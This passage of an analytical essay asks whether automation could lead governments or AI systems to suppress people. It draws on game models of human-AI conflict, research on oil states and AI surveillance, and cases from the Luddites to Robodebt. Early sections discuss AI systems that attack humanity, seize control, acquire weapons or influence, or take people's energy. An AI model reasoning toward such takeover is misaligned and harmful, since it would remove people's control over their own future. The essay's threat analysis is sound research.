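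Even when trade is worth more than attacking, peace depends on each side trusting the other to cooperate. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a likelihood of about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to show that they intend to cooperate.

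The article cites evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases the trading partners were human, with similar needs and lifespans, so the findings are only weak evidence that trade would reduce violence between humans and AI systems.

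The proposed rights could make war less likely and gradual disempowerment more likely. AI systems that own property could buy more computers. Salib and Goldstein accept that such systems might also buy weapons or political influence, and they suggest legal duties to prevent this, including a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Enforcing those duties would require courts and regulators that people still controlled.

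Giving AI systems rights could also make it harder for people to take back control later. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite and withdraw the rights if AI systems do something terrible, such as attempting a takeover. But if people lost influence gradually, there might be no such event. A movement that wanted to take decisions back from AI-owned companies would then be threatening lawful property, and the police would have a duty to protect it. The first people to be suppressed might be breaking laws that an earlier generation had passed to prevent conflict between humans and AI systems.

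### More than two players

Neither humanity nor AI is likely to act as a single player. Salib and Goldstein call treating them that way a simplification, though they add that millions of copies of one AI system might share the same goals and act together. They give no similar reason to expect humanity to act together, and their account shows why it would be divided, since the company that shuts down a system keeps the benefit while everyone bears the risk that the system will retaliate.

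Divisions among people could make suppression easier. An AI side wouldn't have to defeat humanity if it could make deals with some people, such as the loyalists in Jedlička's scenario whose incomes depend on AI. Fearon sets aside the related problem that leaders may gain from a war while others bear the losses, though he considers it very important in practice. In the worked example, each side bears its own losses. A ruler with automated forces might bear almost none, and an early crackdown is attractive when a contest would bring few losses.

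Divisions among AI systems would help people. Goldstein recommends building systems that think in very different ways, so that they find it harder to coordinate. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't agree to rush him. People might also have AI systems on their side. A contest over control would then be more like a civil war, with people and machines in both camps, than a war between species.

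The most dangerous conflict might be between human states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to countries racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk that one will attack before a rival succeeds. A government in that position could treat citizens who wanted to slow AI down as helping the enemy. The two-player models can't represent this, because the reason for suppressing people would come from a third party, the rival state.

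### AI that needs nothing from people

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that could last well after AI is better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. An AI that is extremely good at one thing loses a lot by spending time on anything else. In their example, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers, and which is limited by its supply of computer chips, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for its search.

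The answer changes if energy is the limiting resource. People need energy to live, so an AI that could do the same maintenance with less would gain by taking the energy they use. Salib and Goldstein write that it would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". This resembles the shortage of land and energy that Duvenaud expects after a long period of growth. According to the article, a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But a system whose goal has no natural limit could use up the new supply too.

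Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument for peace fails completely if an AI could defeat humanity with almost no effort or loss. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on anthills and says that strategic models no longer apply. Such a system would have little reason to suppress people, like a ruler whose power was completely secure, and the harm would come from neglect.

People could try to keep bargaining power that doesn't depend on their work. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, which would hurt AI systems far more than people. Even an imperfect version would help by increasing the expected harm from a conflict. But if people started building it after losing control, they would be weak but rapidly gaining strength, which is when the other side does best to strike, so the system would have to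 be in place while people were still strong enough to protect it.

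## Data on protest and repression in oil states and under AI surveillance

Political scientists have recorded how governments responded to many thousands of protests. These records show how often resistance brings repression, but they can't establish what an automated state would do, because all of these governments still needed human soldiers and workers. Two conditions in the models are a government that doesn't need to tax its people and one that can watch them cheaply. Oil states come fairly close to the first, and Chinese cities to the second.

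### Whether protest brings repression

*State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport 2007) reviews about forty years of statistical research. Every study that tested whether governments repress more when people challenge them found that they do, whatever countries, years or measures it used. Davenport calls this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness". His definition of repression ranges from surveillance and bans to mass killing, but excludes harm that people suffer merely because a society is unequal.

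The law is less grim than it sounds, because most of these studies measured only repression and not the government's other responses. A study of this kind would count the US government's purges of the labour movement's most radical members in the mid-1930s, but not the improvements it was making to workers' conditions through the Wagner Act at the same time. Many of the figures on protest also come from newspapers, which tend to cover large or violent events, so small protests that the authorities ignored may be missing from the data.

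Whether people are repressed seems to depend on what they demand as well as what they do. Davenport expects governments to be more likely to repress people who want to replace the country's leaders or its whole political and economic system. His example is the American Communist Party, which faced severe repression even though its behaviour was mostly tame. People who wanted to take the economy back from AI-run institutions would have similarly large aims, so mild methods might not protect them.

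Repression does not reliably reduce dissent. In some of the studies Davenport reviewed, it reduced dissent, while in others it increased dissent or had no effect. He calls this the "Punishment Puzzle", because governments nearly always respond to protest with repression, even though it often fails. Some governments may be misjudging what repression will achieve, which the models of rational elites do not allow for.

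Almost all studies also find that democracies repress less than other states, and limits on executive power appear to help most. Some studies suggest that repression falls only once a country reaches the highest levels of democracy. If the same holds in reverse, a country might lose most of this protection after a fairly small decline in its institutions, long before it became a dictatorship.

### Using rain to separate cause from effect

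Protesters and governments anticipate each other, so the correlation between protest and repression is hard to interpret. People who expect a beating may stay at home, and police may arrest the organisers before a march begins. Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), used rainfall to get around this problem. Heavy rain keeps some people off the streets, but it shouldn't otherwise affect whether a government orders a crackdown. If repression is lower on wet days, the likely reason is that there is less protest.

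Ritter and Conrad applied the method to daily records from 1,159 provinces in 54 African countries between 1990 and 2012, and from 48 US states between 1974 and 1995. The table shows how many additional events the authorities repressed for each additional protest, strike or riot. The figures come from a correction published under the same title by Ritter and Monroe (2024), which fixed two data errors without changing the conclusions. Monroe is Conrad's later name.

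| | Extra events repressed per extra event | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa, simple correlation | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| African non-democracies, using rainfall | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| African democracies, using rainfall | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| US states, using rainfall | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

Ritter and Conrad argue that protest leads to repression in democracies but not in dictatorships because dictatorships do much of their repressing in advance, through curfews, surveillance and arrests. Only very determined people still protest after that, and since repression has already failed to stop them, the government may try concessions instead. Democracies find it harder to justify repressing people who haven't done anything yet, so they wait until a protest starts. Democracies can therefore repress less overall, as Davenport found, while responding to each protest with repression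 more predictably.

The method has weaknesses. Ritter and Conrad assumed that non-democracies use more preventive repression, without measuring it. They also used two measures of rain, the day's total and that total's share of the year's rainfall. In African non-democracies, a higher total went with less protest and a higher share with more, but in democracies both relationships were reversed. The two measures overlap, so their separate effects are hard to interpret, but this pattern isn't what one would expect if rain simply kept people at home.

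The estimates also describe only protests that rain can prevent. A government might well ignore a protest that rain would have prevented and still crush a serious attempt to overthrow it. Ritter and Conrad don't conclude that dissent fails to provoke repression in dictatorships. Their results are better evidence that counting crackdowns measures suppression poorly. If AI makes it easy to stop protests before they start, a highly repressive state might have few protests and few visible crackdowns.

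### Whether oil makes states less democratic

Rentier states are the best available evidence on governments that don't depend on their people's work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring oil wealth as fuel exports relative to the size of the economy and scoring democracy from 0 to 10. Among states with similar incomes, religious makeup and earlier democracy scores, those that relied more on oil became less democratic. Fuel exports as large relative to the economy as those of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait were associated with a loss of about 1.5 points.

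Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. The rentier theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers, whereas a mine or an oil field can enrich a government with very little labour.

Ross also tried to find out why oil had this effect by adding possible explanations to his model one at a time and checking how much of the effect each accounted for. Low taxes on people and companies accounted for about 17 per cent, government spending for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers for their size. These tests are crude and leave most of the effect unexplained.

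The main doubt is whether oil caused the difference. Oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil, such as their history as monarchies or colonies. When Ross checked for this by comparing each country only with itself over time, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant, a result he reported in a footnote.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, centres on this objection. Haber and Menaldo assembled data going back to the nineteenth century to observe countries before and after they came to rely on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their resource income grew, and in some of their tests countries became more democratic. They also compared oil states with neighbours that had no oil, because oil might keep a dictatorship in place without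 making it more authoritarian.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments gained control of it when they nationalised the industry. The dispute has continued, partly because researchers mean different things by "political resource curse". Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some mean oil makes autocracies last longer, while others mean it makes regimes in general more stable.

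If Ross and Andersen are right, whether AI wealth makes a government more independent of its people depends on who collects it. A government that owned the AI systems, or could easily tax the companies that did, would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If AI companies kept most of the profits, as foreign oil companies once did, the government would be less independent of its people, though it might depend on the companies instead.

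### Whether oil states abuse people more

A state can be undemocratic without being violent. In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) looked directly at killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in 141 states between 1977 and 1999. They argue that repression normally reduces a government's income, because prisoners pay no tax and people who see their neighbours disappear become less willing to pay, but that a government funded by oil loses much less.

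They used a scale of abuse from 0 to 8 and counted a state as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export earnings. After allowing for democracy, income, war, violent dissent and the previous year's abuse, exporters were about 12 percentage points less likely to have one of the three lowest scores, but only half a percentage point more likely to have one of the two highest. On average, exporters scored about a third of a point higher. The difference could build up over time, because abuse in one year makes abuse in the next more likely.

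The difference was larger when DeMeritt and Young compared states with the lowest and highest oil and gas income per person. Those with the highest were 3.7 percentage points more likely to get the worst possible score. But this result was less robust. It lost statistical significance in most of their tests when they allowed for the Middle East and North Africa being unusual, and also when they allowed each level of democracy to have its own effect. They also did not compare each country only with itself, the check that removed Ross's result.

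These figures suggest that no longer needing taxpayers makes governments somewhat more abusive but does not lead them to mass killing. DeMeritt and Young think oil rulers avoid the worst abuses because extreme violence provokes rebellion later. If so, oil removes the restraint of needing taxpayers but leaves the risk of rebellion. A ruler whose machines could defeat any rebellion would face neither restraint, though the models suggest that such a ruler might also have less reason to repress people.

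### How oil-rich dictators handle mass protest

The same restraint might be weaker in oil states if they can survive the anger that repression causes. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, studied protest movements around the world between 1945 and 2006. They found that repression was more likely to end protests in oil-rich autocracies and more likely to enlarge them in oil-poor ones. They argue that oil helps a dictator withstand criticism at home and abroad, and that people tend to give up once they see that the government can keep repressing them without consequences.

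They illustrate this with the Arab uprisings of 2011, when repression ended the protests in Bahrain but not in Egypt or Tunisia. But Libya had more oil than all three, and Muammar Gaddafi's attempt to crush the uprising there led to a civil war, foreign intervention and his death. A dataset of mass protests also leaves out every movement that a government broke up before it grew large. If oil states are also better at breaking up movements early, the ones that do grow large may be unusually strong, and the data would understate how effective repression is.

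The 2020 study *Curving the Resource Curse* finds that low levels of oil and gas revenue make nonviolent resistance more likely, and only high levels make it less likely. It suggests that a moderately rich government may give people something to fight over without being able to buy off or control them all. If income from AI had the same effect, protest would peak fairly early in the growth of that income, perhaps in the middle period when Duvenaud's activists appear.

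Whether resistance is violent may also matter. Peace Science Digest's *Oil-Rich Dictatorships Will Not Be Overthrown by Armed Rebellions* summarises research that found oil wealth blocked democratic change mainly when people revolted violently. Oil revenue can buy weapons to fight rebels, but it is less useful against a peaceful crowd that soldiers don't want to shoot.

### Norway and Saudi Arabia

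Norway shows that oil wealth does not have to lead to repression. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its economy, compared with 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it already had strong institutions when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Voters and parliament could therefore decide what to do with the money, and they put much of it into a public fund.

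Saudi Arabia found oil in 1938, six years after Ibn Saud founded the kingdom, and it has never had an elected national parliament. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and benefits, and his government banned demonstrations. In 2016 it executed Nimr al-Nimr, a Shia cleric who had led calls for protest in the east. This mix of payments and repression closely resembles what the models suggest for a rich automated state.

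Many of the countries automating fastest are rich democracies, so they might turn out more like Norway. Ross's estimates give some support for this. A large oil discovery lowered the predicted democracy score by 0.93 points in a country with an income of $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points in one with an income of $8,000.

However, Norway never stopped needing its people, since most adults work and the government still collects a great deal of tax from them. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large unearned income, but not that it would survive if its citizens' work became worthless. Saudi Arabia is closer to that condition, because foreigners do most of the work in its private sector. But it never had democratic institutions to lose, so neither country shows what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed workers.

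### When a group's work is worth little

*Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), by Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, models a group in power that must share a country's natural wealth with a rival group. Killing members of the rival group leaves fewer people to share with, but the country also loses their work. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, labour is unproductive, and the group in power can't easily keep the money for itself.

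Suppose, for illustration, that a peace agreement entitles each member of a rival group to $10,000 a year from oil, and that each member's work is worth $15,000 a year to the rulers. The rulers gain $5,000 a year from each member who stays alive. If the work is worth only $2,000, they lose $8,000 a year on each member. Automation could make people's work almost worthless while greatly increasing the wealth to be shared.

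In this example, people become a burden only because they have a right to a share. If the rulers could keep all the money, a person who produced $2,000 would still be worth something to them. An automated state might therefore be less likely to deliberately kill people it neglected than people who had just won a legal claim to part of its wealth, unless the neglected people held land or energy that the state wanted. The danger would be greatest if people won that claim before they had any means of defending it.

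Esteban, Morelli and Rohner tested the model by comparing countries and ethnic groups within countries. They found that mass killing was more likely where there was oil, gas or diamonds, and where the model's other conditions held. But mass killings are rare, so the estimates depend on a small number of cases. Countries where labour is unproductive also tend to be poor, badly governed and prone to war, so it is hard to tell which of these factors matters most. None of the killings happened because machines had replaced people.

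The model also leaves out moral objections. Most rulers who could profit from killing part of the population don't do it, even in poor oil states. Unlike the models of repression, this model includes a selfish reason for killing people that applies even when they can't revolt.

### Whether surveillance reduces protest in China

China provides the best data on AI and protest because its local governments publish records of many of their purchases. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared these records with news reports of local unrest and found that local governments, and police agencies in particular, bought more facial recognition technology after unrest.

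They then used weather, much as Ritter and Conrad did, to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Some kinds of weather make protest more likely, but this weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition. The technology therefore seems to have prevented some protests.

This is stronger evidence than a simple fall in protest would be, but it isn't conclusive. The places that bought more cameras might also have hired more informers or threatened more organisers, and variation in the weather can't separate the effects of those measures from the effect of the cameras. News reports of unrest in China are incomplete because the state censors the press. If local officials who invested in surveillance were also better at hiding protests, the technology would look more effective than it was.

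Beraja and colleagues also found that companies that won these contracts later developed more software, including products for private customers. Suppression can thus help an AI industry grow, which gives the industry a commercial reason to support the government. This is better evidence for Jedlička's bloc of AI loyalists than anything in the scenarios, though a company that sells cameras to the police would not necessarily side with them in a revolt.

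Surveillance may also affect how many concessions people get. Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that dictators often spend money on everyone because they don't know who their opponents are. Suppose two people in a hundred would organise a revolt. A ruler who can't identify them might have to spend $1 on each person, or $100 in total. If surveillance identifies the two, and arresting each one costs $10, the ruler can spend $20 and give the other ninety-eight nothing.

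Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced a digital police surveillance system at different times. After introducing the system, county governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The comparison assumes that, without the system, these outcomes would have changed in similar ways in counties that introduced it earlier and later. That would be wrong if, for instance, officials introduced it first where they expected trouble. The system also predates today's AI, which can search much larger amounts of video and text.

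Xu's finding weakens the hope that a government in a very rich economy would keep people content because doing so would be cheap. A government that could afford generous payments might still stop making them once people could no longer threaten it.

### AI used against protesters

Both democracies and autocracies now use AI for surveillance. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six systems, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Russia's Sfera, the facial recognition vans used by British police, and Flock Safety's number plate cameras in the United States. They found that many of the features that make such systems dangerous were present under both kinds of government, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. For example, governments reused administrative records to punish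 people, and staff often ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge.

Sania and colleagues also found that oversight failed in two ways. Security agencies that ran a centralised system often faced no formal checks. Where many organisations each ran part of a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible. The second pattern resembles the imagined march that several institutions prevented without anyone ordering it, except that in these real cases people chose to use the systems for policing.

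The study can't show how much protest the systems prevented. It covers only six, all of them surveillance, policing or information control systems with enough public documentation in English. Systems that governments keep secret may be worse, and the selection would have excluded harmless ones.

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him online and stopped him in the metro a few days later, apparently after its cameras recognised his face. A court fined him for not giving notice of his one-man demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but the ruling had little practical effect because Russia had already left the Council of Europe.

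In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in November 2025 that police agencies had searched Flock's records in connection with protests. Such a search can reveal who drove to a demonstration, and most of the people whose cars appear in the results will never know. Some of the searches may have concerned real crimes, and a search does not stop anyone from protesting.

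Hungary tried to deter people from attending Pride marches with the threat of AI surveillance. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let the government ban the marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. The Budapest march went ahead in June with a far larger crowd than in earlier years, and the threat may have increased turnout. The police later said they would not punish participants.

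The Hungarian case is encouraging, but its outcome depended more on the government than on the technology. Hungary faced an election the following year and was a member of the European Union, so fining tens of thousands of people would have hurt the government politically. Large numbers would not protect marchers from a government that didn't care about such damage, because software can issue a hundred thousand fines almost as easily as one.

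### What oil states still need from people

Oil states depend on far fewer workers than most countries, but those workers can be very powerful. Ross notes that Iran's shah spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by oil workers cut off most of the country's exports. The following February, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and the government fell. A regime with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have faced a strike by oil workers or an army that stopped defending it.

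Money can partly solve the problem of disloyal soldiers even without automation. Demirel-Pegg's *The Demobilization of Protest Campaigns* describes how Bahrain's government brought in foreign troops against protesters in 2011 and kept up the repression until the campaign ended in 2012. The troops came mainly from Saudi Arabia and had few ties to the people they faced. But Bahrain had to persuade another government to send them, and that government could have refused.

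Officials are another check on rulers that oil wealth does not remove. Oil states usually employ many of their citizens, and they need clerks, judges and police officers to carry out orders. Patronage makes these people dependent on the ruler, but the ruler also depends on them. In an automated state, people might depend on the ruler without the ruler needing them. This is the main reason to think that data from oil states understate the danger of repression.

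These studies may also overstate the risk of suppression, because most of the oil states in them had weak institutions before the oil money arrived, and many were already dictatorships. A country with independent courts, competitive elections and a free press would start from a much better position, if it still had them when automation removed its need for workers.

Oil states must also sell most of their oil abroad, which gives their customers some influence, though customers do not necessarily use it to protect people. Bader and Daxecker (2015) argue in *A Chinese Resource Curse?* that depending on the United States as a buyer has been worse for human rights in oil-exporting countries than depending on China. An automated economy might need foreign buyers less than an oil state does, since its companies could trade largely with one another. It would probably still need imported chips and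 the machines that make them, so foreign governments could threaten to cut off these supplies if they were willing to do so to protect another country's protesters.

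## Four cases of people resisting machines and automated decisions

Statistics on protest omit most of what happens between a demand and the response to it. Four disputes over machines or automated decisions show some of it. Two took place in countries with modern courts and elections, one began when almost no workers could vote, and one is ongoing. They are well known partly because the resistance was large or the authorities lost, so they can't show how often resistance succeeds.

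### Machine-breakers in England

In 1811, stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began breaking into workshops at night and smashing knitting frames. They signed their letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The frames were not new and still needed a person to work them. The knitters objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cut wages. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire, where workers attacked machines that did replace them, such as shearing frames for finishing woollen cloth.

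The Luddites had few lawful ways to resist. Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, and hardly any workers could vote. The cloth finishers had petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen trade, but Parliament repealed the laws in 1809.

The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. A few soldiers had doubts. When Luddites attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire in April 1812, one of the soldiers guarding it refused to fire on them, and a court martial sentenced him to 300 lashes. But the others fired, and the attack failed.

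Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while, whereas the Yorkshire cloth finishers gained almost nothing and their trade largely disappeared within a generation. This fits the idea that people get concessions when someone still needs their work. But this is only one comparison, and the two trades differed in other ways.

Farm labourers had a similar grievance in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income, and machines were taking that work away. That August, labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines and burning farm buildings, often after sending threats signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties.

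Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines were a cause of the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with the machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. Farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in the 1830s, but they had not been more prone to unrest before.

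The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparisons, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, while the soil method gave 6.4 to 6.6. The larger figure is hard to believe because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Missing data probably inflated it. Caprettini and Voth found many of the machines through newspaper advertisements, but only 11 per cent of the parishes where rioters are known to have attacked a machine had such advertisements. If each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, the soil estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine.

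The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns. Labourers who lived near a town could look for other work there instead of rioting. If AI replaced most kinds of work at once, people would have no such alternative, so this finding suggests that AI would cause more unrest than earlier automation did.

Some farmers raised wages or put their machines away, and some magistrates advised others to do the same. In December 1830 the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to stop giving way. The army put down the riots and judges passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. Farmers still needed these labourers for the harvest, and Caprettini and Voth found that the machines did not affect summer unemployment, but that need did not protect the rioters.

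The riots may have slowed the spread of machines. An early abstract of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted, but the published article's abstract and conclusions don't mention this.

### Who gained from the Swing riots

The riots also seem to have helped bring about the 1832 Reform Act. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Most of the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, increased their share of seats from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. The riots explain about half of that rise in the most cautious estimates and all of it in others. The riots do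 not predict the 1830 results, so the places that had them probably did not already favour reform.

Members of Parliament (MPs) reacted differently. In March 1831, before that second election, the House of Commons had backed the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that rural riots near an MP's constituency did not affect how the MP voted. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and some MPs supported the bill because they expected to benefit from it. The two findings are compatible because rural voters lived near the burning barns, while most MPs did not live in the places they represented.

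The rioters did not get the vote, which went to better-off householders and tenant farmers. Both main parties had supported the crackdown. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief much harsher, and a court sentenced six Dorset farm labourers to transportation for swearing a secret oath when they formed a union.

This result fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a frightened elite shares power with the people who threaten it. In 1832 the elite shared power with the middle class and went on suppressing the labourers. The same could happen to people who resist AI-run institutions, if their unrest led rulers to reward engineers and officials for their loyalty instead of giving way to the protesters.

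### Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to look for welfare overpayments. From 2015 it compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the Department of Human Services assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits in the second half. That averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income in the second half. The department would demand some of the benefits back unless the person could prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

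Officials had good reason to know this would not work. In 2014, the department's own analysis showed that averaging gave the wrong amount for just over 95 per cent of debts, according to the *Summary of the report*, the Attorney-General's Department's digest of findings by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme. Government lawyers warned the same year that the method might be unlawful. But ministers wanted savings, and officials removed references to averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet.

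At this stage the scheme's harm came mostly from neglect, because officials wanted to recover money and gave little thought to what would happen to people who did not owe it. The government wrongly took more than A$750 million from about 381,000 people. Some went without food to pay, and some took their own lives.

By the end of 2016, people were complaining to the department, journalists and charities. Some of the department's staff objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, went to her superiors and eventually wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns. Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, made the system easier to use and required staff to carry out a manual step before calculating a debt from averaged income, but he kept the averaging.

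His office also targeted critics. When a woman wrote an opinion piece about her experience with a welfare debt, which had not come from Robodebt, the department and the minister's office gave journalists details of her case. Tudge said the aim was to correct the record, and his media adviser, Rachelle Miller, testified that lawyers had allowed the office to release specific details that contradicted a critic's story (The New Daily, 2023).

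Miller also told the Royal Commission that fewer people then spoke to the media, "which was the intention". In passages of the Commission's report reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded that the release was largely responsible for the fall in critical stories, though she accepted that other things might also have contributed. She pointed out that Tudge's office publicised cases in which people did owe money but did not publicise the department's mistakes. She called his use of people's information an "abuse of that power", made worse because many of them depended on his department for their livelihood.

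Releasing a critic's details to deter other critics is a mild form of suppression. Of the four cases, this one shows most clearly how neglect can turn into suppression when people complain. This could happen without anyone hating welfare recipients, because complaints threatened the savings and the minister's reputation, and his office had information it could use to discourage them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, did not stop the scheme either. The Ombudsman began an inquiry in January 2017 and found three months later that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that inquiry, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the original proposal. The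 commission referred neither official for prosecution, partly because criminal courts could not use some of their key admissions as evidence.

Elections did not end the scheme. Robodebt was still running when Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to the cabinet as a minister, won the May 2019 election as prime minister.

Legal action succeeded where complaints had failed. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by a barrister who assisted the Royal Commission, describes how a student engaged Victoria Legal Aid to challenge the scheme in the Federal Court in 2019. After she sued, the department cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide, but a second claimant's case kept the issue before the court. The government's most senior legal adviser warned in September that parts of the method were unlawful. In November the government stopped relying on averaging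 alone and conceded the second case.

Full repayment and an apology took longer. The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money. A settlement in 2021 paid people about A$112 million, and evidence from the Royal Commission later led to an appeal and a second settlement of A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the second sum. The judge approved it in June 2026, in a judgment whose headnote referred to a "fiasco in public administration" (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The Royal Commission depended on an election, since a new government set it up after winning office in 2022.

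The government did not need these people's work, and many of them relied on the government for their income. In both respects they resembled the population that writers on gradual disempowerment expect. They still won because a judge could declare the scheme illegal and the government was willing to obey. Without an independent court, it is hard to see what would have stopped the scheme.

### The exam algorithm that lasted four days

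When the pandemic closed English schools in 2020, pupils could not sit their exams. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used an algorithm that fitted the ranking to the school's past results, to keep overall grades close to those of earlier years. A brilliant pupil could miss out on a top grade because nobody at the same school had earned one recently. For very small classes, the algorithm relied more on teachers' predictions, which helped private schools.

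Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Some pupils lost university places that day.

They protested outside the Department for Education in London, and several threatened to sue. MPs from the governing Conservative Party also complained. On 15 August Ofqual published guidance on appeals and withdrew it within hours. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had insisted he would not reverse the policy, according to PoliticsHome's *Downgraded A-Level and GCSE results ditched as Gavin Williamson U-turns*. On 17 August he apologised, and pupils got the grades their teachers had predicted if these were higher.

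Timing helped the pupils, because hundreds of thousands of families learned the results on the same morning and could compare them with what teachers had expected. Robodebt letters went out separately over several years, so each person could easily believe the mistake was their own. Welfare recipients also faced a stigma that teenagers with good school reports did not.

Giving way cost the government little money, though it had to accept far higher grades than in previous years, and universities had to find room for the extra students. Refusing would have been harder, because the government needed the pupils' teachers and their parents' votes, even if it had no immediate need for the pupils' own work. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* gives one reason for the change as letting head teachers and their staff concentrate on reopening schools in two weeks.

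Afterwards it was unclear who had been in charge. A House of Commons committee questioned Ofqual about a government statement implying that the regulator had decided to change the grades. This confusion did not delay the reversal, because either the government or Ofqual could have switched to teachers' grades and the software could not have blocked the change. People who depended on a system they no longer understood might not have had such an easy alternative.

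### Towns and campaigners against AI companies

Resistance to AI companies has been most effective where they want to build data centres. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise, and the use of farmland and water, and many feel that officials made agreements with developers in secret. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth US$64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and another US$98 billion in roughly the following three months. These totals overstate what opponents achieved, since the projects can still be built later or elsewhere.

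In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and redesigned the cooling to need much less water. Residents had won a concession on water but had not gained control over whether the data centre was built.

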